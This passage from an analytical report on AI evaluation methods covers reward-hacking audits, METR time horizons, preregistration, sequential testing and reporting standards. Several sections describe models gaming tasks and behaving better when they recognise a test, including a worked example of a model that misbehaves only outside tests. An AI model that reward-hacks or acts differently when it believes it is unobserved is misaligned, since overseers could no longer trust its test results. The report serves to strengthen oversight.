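They also looked for reward hacking, which means getting a score in a way the task forbids, such as training on the data used for checking. An AI auditor found none in Opus 5.5's final submissions. With 42 runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of reward hacking is about 7%. If the runs on each task are so alike that they count as one, there are seven independent results and the bound is 35%. The auditor was based on Opus 5.5, and people checked only the submissions it flagged, so they would not have noticed any cases it missed. The prompts and tasks were also designed to discourage cheating. The result makes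 it unlikely that cheating inflated the scores much, but it is weak evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

The result probably overstates AI's ability in real research. The tasks give quick, clear feedback, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had the scoring method, so the model was at a disadvantage in the second comparison.

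*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a different research skill, judging which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and the result was less impressive. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the model would be about 50% to 70%, so it may have done no better than guessing. At low reasoning effort, it scored 48%.

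When Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement from TasteVal into the AI Futures Model, a published model of AI progress, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the rate continues, that it applies to frontier research, and that unmeasured skills, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

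### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how quickly AI is becoming able to work alone. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

Most of METR's roughly 230 tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chose self-contained tasks that software can score automatically. To measure how long the tasks take people, it hired skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience and took the geometric mean of their successful times. It used estimates where it had no reliable times. The professionals were new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code might finish much faster.

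METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success is

1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
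| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than twice Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon is less than 1.5 times as long. Neither threshold is ideal for judging risk. Someone who can try many times might care about tasks that a model completes 10% of the time, and the fitted curve puts that horizon at about 480 hours for Opus 4.6. A company that needs 99% reliability would look at the 99% horizon, which the same curve puts at about 20 seconds. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, because none of METR's tasks takes more than 30 hours and METR found that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which distorts the curve.

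A few tasks can also change the result a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Most of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 did especially well, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects noise in the estimate. Seven hours is well within the original interval.

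Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans bias the models' time horizons in both directions. The tasks rated longest are partly those whose times were overestimated, just as the best fund managers are partly lucky. METR's rough correction for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Leaving out people who failed a task has the opposite effect, because they would probably have needed more time than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting their attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

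Some doublings of an AI time horizon can be harder than others, even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

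METR's list is also incomplete. When METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too weak to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals. By mid-2026, METR had not published horizons for some strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models, and a missing result is not evidence that a model is safe.

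In May, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. This gives some reassurance that AI can't yet take over such work, but how much depends, as with any result of zero, on the number of designs and on how hard the testers tried to get good ones.

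### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that test cases are a fair sample of real use. That assumption fails if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

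Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its expected failure rate in testing is 0.2%, and there is a 55% chance that 300 tests will find no failures. If the testers knew how often the model recognised tests, they would count only 30 of the 300. If none failed, the upper bound on the model's real failure rate would then be 9.5% instead of 1%. If the model recognised every test, even a million clean results would give no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

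Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and a model may behave well for the same reasons in tests and in ordinary use. Testers can check for a difference by comparing the model's behaviour in cases it identifies as tests with its behaviour in cases it doesn't. But the comparison may be unfair, because extreme or artificial requests are both easier to recognise as tests and more likely to provoke misbehaviour. Using realistic cases in both groups reduces this problem.

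It is also hard to measure how often a model recognises a test. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system search the records of 16 TasteVal runs by Fable 5.1 and 16 by GPT-6 Astra. Fable mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of its runs, and often followed the stricter reading of a rule in case the grader disqualified its work. Following the stricter reading is good behaviour, but Fable might be less careful when it doesn't expect anyone to check. The search found no written sign that GPT-6 Astra knew it was in a test. With only 16 runs, however, the true rate of such signs could be as high as 17% (the 95% upper bound), and a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

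## Set reporting standards for alignment evaluations

Readers can allow for luck, selection and leakage only if testers disclose how they got a result. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The developer usually runs the evaluation, decides what to publish and benefits from a good score, so outsiders may have no way to notice a mistake. The table lists six reporting rules that would help, with their drawbacks.

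| Rule | Error it prevents | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register every run | Publishing only the best results | Record keeping and some loss of secrecy | Call the bad runs "debugging" |
| Fix hypotheses and stopping rules in advance | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Less freedom to follow up surprises | Write a vague plan, or several plans |
| Seal a holdout | Tuning the model to the test | New questions for each major version | Train on near-copies of the questions |
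| State the elicitation effort | Mistaking a weak attempt for a weak model | Staff time and computing | Spend many hours on poor methods |
| Give intervals and power | Treating a small test as proof of safety | More test cases | Count rewordings as independent cases |
| Use independent evaluators | Lenient choices by people who want a pass | Fees, delay and access for outsiders | Hire the most lenient evaluator |

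The register matters most, because the other rules are easy to evade without it. A developer could write 20 plans in advance and publish only the one that worked. Keeping a register need not take much work, since Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, already saves a log of each run. Agreeing on what counts as a run is harder. A sensible rule would count every run on the real test questions, even one that crashes, and have developers use separate practice questions to fix bugs.

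In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe how they elicited the model's abilities, including their prompts, tools, fine-tuning and limits on computing. Developers could also graph the score against the effort spent. If doubling the number of tries still raises the score, the model can probably do more than the test found.

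Independent evaluators need protection from the companies that pay them. A developer should name the evaluator before testing starts and agree that the evaluator can publish bad results. The evaluator's choice of test matters too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, expects new outside evaluators to run automated tests among their first, and its guide concentrates on existing tests. Existing automated tests are cheap and consistent, but developers may have already tuned their models to the public ones.

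### Rules for investment firms

Investment firms could once impress clients by showing them only the accounts that had done best. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) prevent this by requiring firms to group their accounts into composites, each containing all the accounts that follow one strategy. Every real, fee-paying account for which the firm makes the investment decisions must be in at least one composite.

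- When a client leaves, the account's past returns stay in the composite.
- A firm can't apply a new definition of a composite to past results.
- It can't join simulated returns to real ones.
- It can't convert returns for less than a year into an annual figure.
- It has to follow the standards across the whole firm, and can't claim to comply "except for" some of them.

An AI developer could combine in a single record the results of all model versions that took the same safety test, including abandoned versions. Later changes to the scoring wouldn't erase old failures. The developer would report results from simulated workplaces separately from results in real use.

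However, copying the standards exactly would leave a large gap. A firm can leave accounts that pay no fees out of its composites, so it can still try strategies with its own money and show clients only the successful ones, much as fund companies do with incubated funds. A developer's private test versions have no customers either, so an AI standard would have to include them explicitly.

The standards also show how limited an audit can be. Outside verification is optional and covers a firm's policies and procedures. Verified firms have to tell clients that verification "does not provide assurance on the accuracy of any specific performance report". Clients who want more assurance can ask for a separate examination of one composite. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that an AI company has a good testing policy hasn't confirmed that any particular model is safe.

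### What registration changed in medicine

Medical researchers register a trial by publicly stating, before they know the results, which outcome is the main one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

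Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported success.

The registered trials in this sample are exactly those published after 2000, so other changes around that time could have contributed to the drop in trials finding a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether newer drugs faced tougher comparators, but the share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. The drop also appears among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, where 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. It therefore isn't explained by the older trials more often measuring something easier to change than survival, such as blood pressure or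 the width of an artery. A shortage of effective new drugs could also explain the drop. The evidence favours registration as the explanation, but one before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop it caused. If registration has a similar effect in AI, readers should expect fewer spectacular scores and perfect safety records.

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the main US register added a results database in 2007, but that only 36% of trials completed that year had posted results. An AI register should therefore open an entry automatically when a run starts, and mark it overdue if no result follows.

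CONSORT, medicine's main reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends a diagram that accounts for every patient from recruitment to analysis. Its 2020 extension, CONSORT-AI, recommends that researchers testing an AI system state its version, explain how people used it, and analyse its errors. A similar diagram would help with alignment tests. Suppose testers plan 1,000 cases, 40 crash, and the model misbehaves in 10 of the other 960. The failure rate is about 1% if the crashes were unrelated to the model's behaviour, but it could be as high as 5% if the model would have misbehaved in all 40 crashed cases.

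### Preregistering a test of software that anyone can rerun

*Preregistration* means making a dated record of the hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The paper studies how safety scores change with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and finds that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect. When several methods are reasonable, testers can name one in advance as the main analysis and publish the results of the others too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* did this for 18 combinations of choices, and for 384 in a more exploratory analysis.

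Testers can plan an evaluation in advance and still learn as they go. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, lets testers change the plan as long as they document and justify the changes. Readers can then tell which results the testers predicted and which they found by exploring.

Preregistration is easier to fake in AI than in medicine. Testers can run a model overnight, see the result and then register it as a prediction, whereas doctors can't secretly run a five-year trial before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to a method and then running it on the next suitable model to come out, so that nobody can tune the method to that model in advance.

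Thomas and colleagues tried this on studies that use a language model as a measuring tool. In one task, models labelled peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. In another, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, when neither day was really lower on average. The team tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In both tasks, a combination that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce one on the next about 73% of the time. In a preregistered test of their method, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce one on the next, although with only seven cases the 95% interval runs from 42% to almost 100%.

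The method suits alignment tests in which a language model grades the answers, because developers could otherwise adjust the grader until it reports few failures. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model next week, because it requires waiting for another model. Someone could also define a "suitable" model so that only models that are easy to mislead qualify. When Thomas and colleagues restricted the choice to a single developer's models, the method still blocked at least half of the false findings.

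### Checking a model again and again

Developers test models after updates and monitor them in use, which gives them many chances to stop collecting data at a convenient moment. Suppose a new version is exactly as safe as the old one, and testers compare the two after each equal-sized batch of results, reporting a difference as soon as the p-value for all the data so far is below 0.05.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding |
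|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

If researchers check their data enough times, a false finding becomes practically certain. Testers can similarly keep testing a model until they get a long run without failures. A model that misbehaves in 2% of tests will take about 21,000 tests on average to produce 300 clean ones in a row, and software can run them unattended. A developer who reported only those 300 could wrongly claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

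One solution is an error budget, in which testers who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm overall allow 1% for each of five looks. If the batches are of equal size, they can allow about 1.6% for each, because each look includes the earlier data and the errors overlap. For monitoring with no end date, they can allow 2.5% for the first look, 1.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that. The total never exceeds 5%, but the allowance for later looks is so small that testers could easily miss a new problem.

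With *e-values*, testers don't have to plan the number of looks. An e-value works like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds against the claim under test. If the claim is true, the expected balance never exceeds $1, so the chance of the balance ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by the same argument used for the Kalshi bettor who started with $35. Testers can therefore look after every result and stop whenever they like, provided they fix each bet before seeing its outcome.

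Suppose a developer will accept a failure rate of up to 1% and wants to know if the true rate has risen to around 3%. The e-value starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. At a true failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1.

| Week | Tests so far | Failures so far | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 1.2 |
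| 2 | 200 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 9 | 52 |

The alarm sounds in the third week, when the e-value passes 20. If the tests are independent and the true rate stays at or below 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that this alarm will ever sound. Being able to stop at any time makes the evidence somewhat weaker. An ordinary test planned for exactly 300 cases would give a p-value of about 0.004, while an e-value of 52 is equivalent to a p-value of at most 1/52, or about 0.02. After many months of good behaviour, an e-value can also fall so low that it takes a long time to pass 20 after a sudden change. Testers can start a new e-value on fixed dates, but they then have to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among all the e-values.

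### Strong proof for boasts, early action on warnings

A 5% error rate is a convention, and the right rate depends on what people will do with the result. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of not acting if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

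The costs in this table are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm or false claim | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that a model beats experts | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Run more tests for a dangerous ability | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Delay a release by a month | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Withdraw a model that many people use | 30 | 70 | 30% |

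A false claim of superhuman performance might lead a hospital to replace doctors with a worse system, while waiting for better evidence would delay the developer's publicity by a few months. When a system may have a dangerous ability, more testing takes little effort, and failing to detect the ability could be disastrous.

Suppose 2% of new models have some dangerous ability, and a quick test detects it 80% of the time but also flags 10% of harmless models. If the test flags a model, the probability that it is dangerous is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. That is enough to delay a release, even though the test's false positive rate is above the usual 5% standard, but not enough to withdraw a model already in wide use. Suppose instead that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model beats experts. A positive result on a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would raise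 that to 80%, which is still too low to justify an announcement.

False alarms add up over many releases. Among 100 models, testers would needlessly delay about ten, for a total loss of 98. They would also catch an average of 1.6 dangerous models, avoiding a loss of 144. If the false alarm rate were 20% instead of 10%, the loss from needless delays would rise to 196, and delaying after every alarm would no longer be worthwhile. Running a second test first would be better.

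Nobody knows how much harm a disaster would do, so someone could use this reasoning to justify almost any restriction by choosing a large enough estimate. Publishing the estimate before the test makes it easier to challenge. People who disagree widely about the harm can often still agree on actions that take few resources and are easy to reverse.

The strength of evidence required for a claim should depend on the action it is used to support, not on whether it sounds like a boast or a warning. A company can advertise a model by warning that it is dangerously capable. A weak result may justify running more tests but not issuing a press release. A claim that a model is safe needs strong evidence, just as a boast does, because people will rely on it and take fewer precautions.

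### Three objections and some replies

The first objection is that developers replace models before a long record can accumulate. Investment firms have a similar problem when a team moves to a new employer. Under CFA Institute's rules, the new firm can continue the team's record only if substantially all of the investment decision makers came with it, their process stayed largely intact and independent, the supporting records survive, and the track record has no break. AI developers could continue a record after a minor update, but start a new one after retraining a model in a way that might change its behaviour.

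Testers can also give old results partial weight. Suppose the last version passed 3,000 tests without a failure, and the testers decide beforehand to count each of those as a tenth of a test on the new version. If the new version then passes 300 tests without a failure, it has the equivalent of 600 passes, and the upper bound on its failure rate falls from about 1% to about 0.5%. The weight of a tenth is a judgement, and a large change in training could make the old results worthless, so the report should also give the new version's results alone.

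A developer could keep a record across its models, listing every model that it declared safe and every serious failure that later came to light. Twenty such declarations would help readers judge how far to trust the developer's tests, though they would provide little evidence about the newest model.

Another objection to full disclosure is that future models might train on the published questions, and that in biology or cybersecurity the questions could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing that body's statement that it has seen them.

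A confidential register can protect the plan in a similar way. The developer runs the plan through a program that turns any file into a short code, called a hash, and publishes only the code. An auditor who later sees the plan can run the same program and check that the codes match, since changing even one word would produce a different code. Adding random text to the file first stops outsiders from guessing a short plan and checking their guess against the published code. A funding request on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, proposes a format for such commitments and says that almost nobody uses them yet. Hashes don't stop a developer from registering 20 plans and revealing one, so the register also has to number the entries and let the auditor see all of them.

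Strict rules could also slow down warnings. If testers find by accident that a model helps users make a weapon, they should be free to report it without waiting for a preregistered study. They can label the finding as unconfirmed and then repeat the test on new cases. The stricter rules would apply to claims that a model is safe or better than experts. Journalists may drop the word "unconfirmed", so testers should publish the result of the repeat as prominently as the warning.

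### What developers and governments do now

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the most detailed cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The cards covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one card partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. None gave full details of elicitation, and none stated concretely what evidence would disprove its conclusions.

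A virology test shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported in the system card that o3 scored 59% on a version where each question had one correct choice, the same as the older o1. A reader could easily have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which models had to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

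These cards came out before STREAM, and developers may have improved their reporting since. But Carro and colleagues found that more recent cards still give little information about why developers chose particular tests or whether they ran others that they didn't report.

The public record as a whole is worse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and score, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases, though some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores the size of the test. The field for a link to a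 preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, though that doesn't prove that no plans existed. Independent results were more common for safety tests than for general tests or tests of AI agents.

The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to meeting the proposed rules because it is a government body that doesn't sell models. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They described the tasks in joint reports and warned that they had limited time and resources. But the institute still depends on developers for early access, and readers can't tell from a published report what other tests a developer ran privately.

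Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

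This is progress on independence, but the companies choose their own auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards. They could use that month to help write better standards, but they would then be checking companies against their own advice. None of the deadlines covers a register of runs or preregistered tests. Without those, an auditor could approve a company's procedures and still see only the results that the company chose to keep.

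### A one-page checklist

Before the test:

1. State which decision the result will inform, and what result would change it.
2. Name the model version, the main outcome, the scoring rule, and the comparator or acceptable failure rate.
3. Set the number of independent cases and the stopping rule. Calculate the smallest failure rate that the test has an 80% chance of detecting.
4. Put the dated plan in a register that the developer can't edit, using a hash if the content is sensitive.
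5. Choose the evaluator, and agree in writing that the evaluator can publish bad results.

During the test:

6. Log every run on the real questions, including crashes, refusals and abandoned versions.
7. Record the prompts, tools, number of tries and spending. For dangerous abilities, test the model with its safeguards off as well as on.
8. Plant some known failures to measure how many the graders catch.
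9. Open the holdout once, after choosing the final version.
10. Report any serious danger immediately, and label it as unconfirmed.

In the report:

11. Account for every planned case.
12. Give the average and the worst result, with intervals that allow for related cases and repeated looks.
13. List every departure from the plan, and keep exploratory findings separate.
14. Describe any signs that the model recognised the test.
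15. State what the developer withheld, why, and which outsider has seen it.
16. Specify which changes to the model would make a new test necessary.
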